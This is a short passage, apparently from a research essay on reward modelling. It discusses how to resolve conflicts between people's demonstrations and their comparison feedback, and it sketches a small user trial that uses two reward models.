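Developers already use some of these methods on language models, but not because they have measured a conflict. DITTO always gives priority to the demonstrations, which suits its purpose of copying one person's style. DeepSeek's graders score answers against written criteria. Neither case shows what happens when a developer finds that the same people's demonstrations and comparisons disagree and then chooses a method to suit the disagreement.

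A developer could run a small trial without MIRD's repeated simulations by training one reward model on demonstrations and another on comparisons from the same people. A language model would then write several answers to each new request. The user would get the answer both reward models ranked first or, if they disagreed, the shorter of their two top choices, with an offer to add what the longer one contained. Other users would get answers from a model trained on the merged data. A few weeks later, the developer would ask both groups whether their problem was solved, and count how often people accepted the offer.
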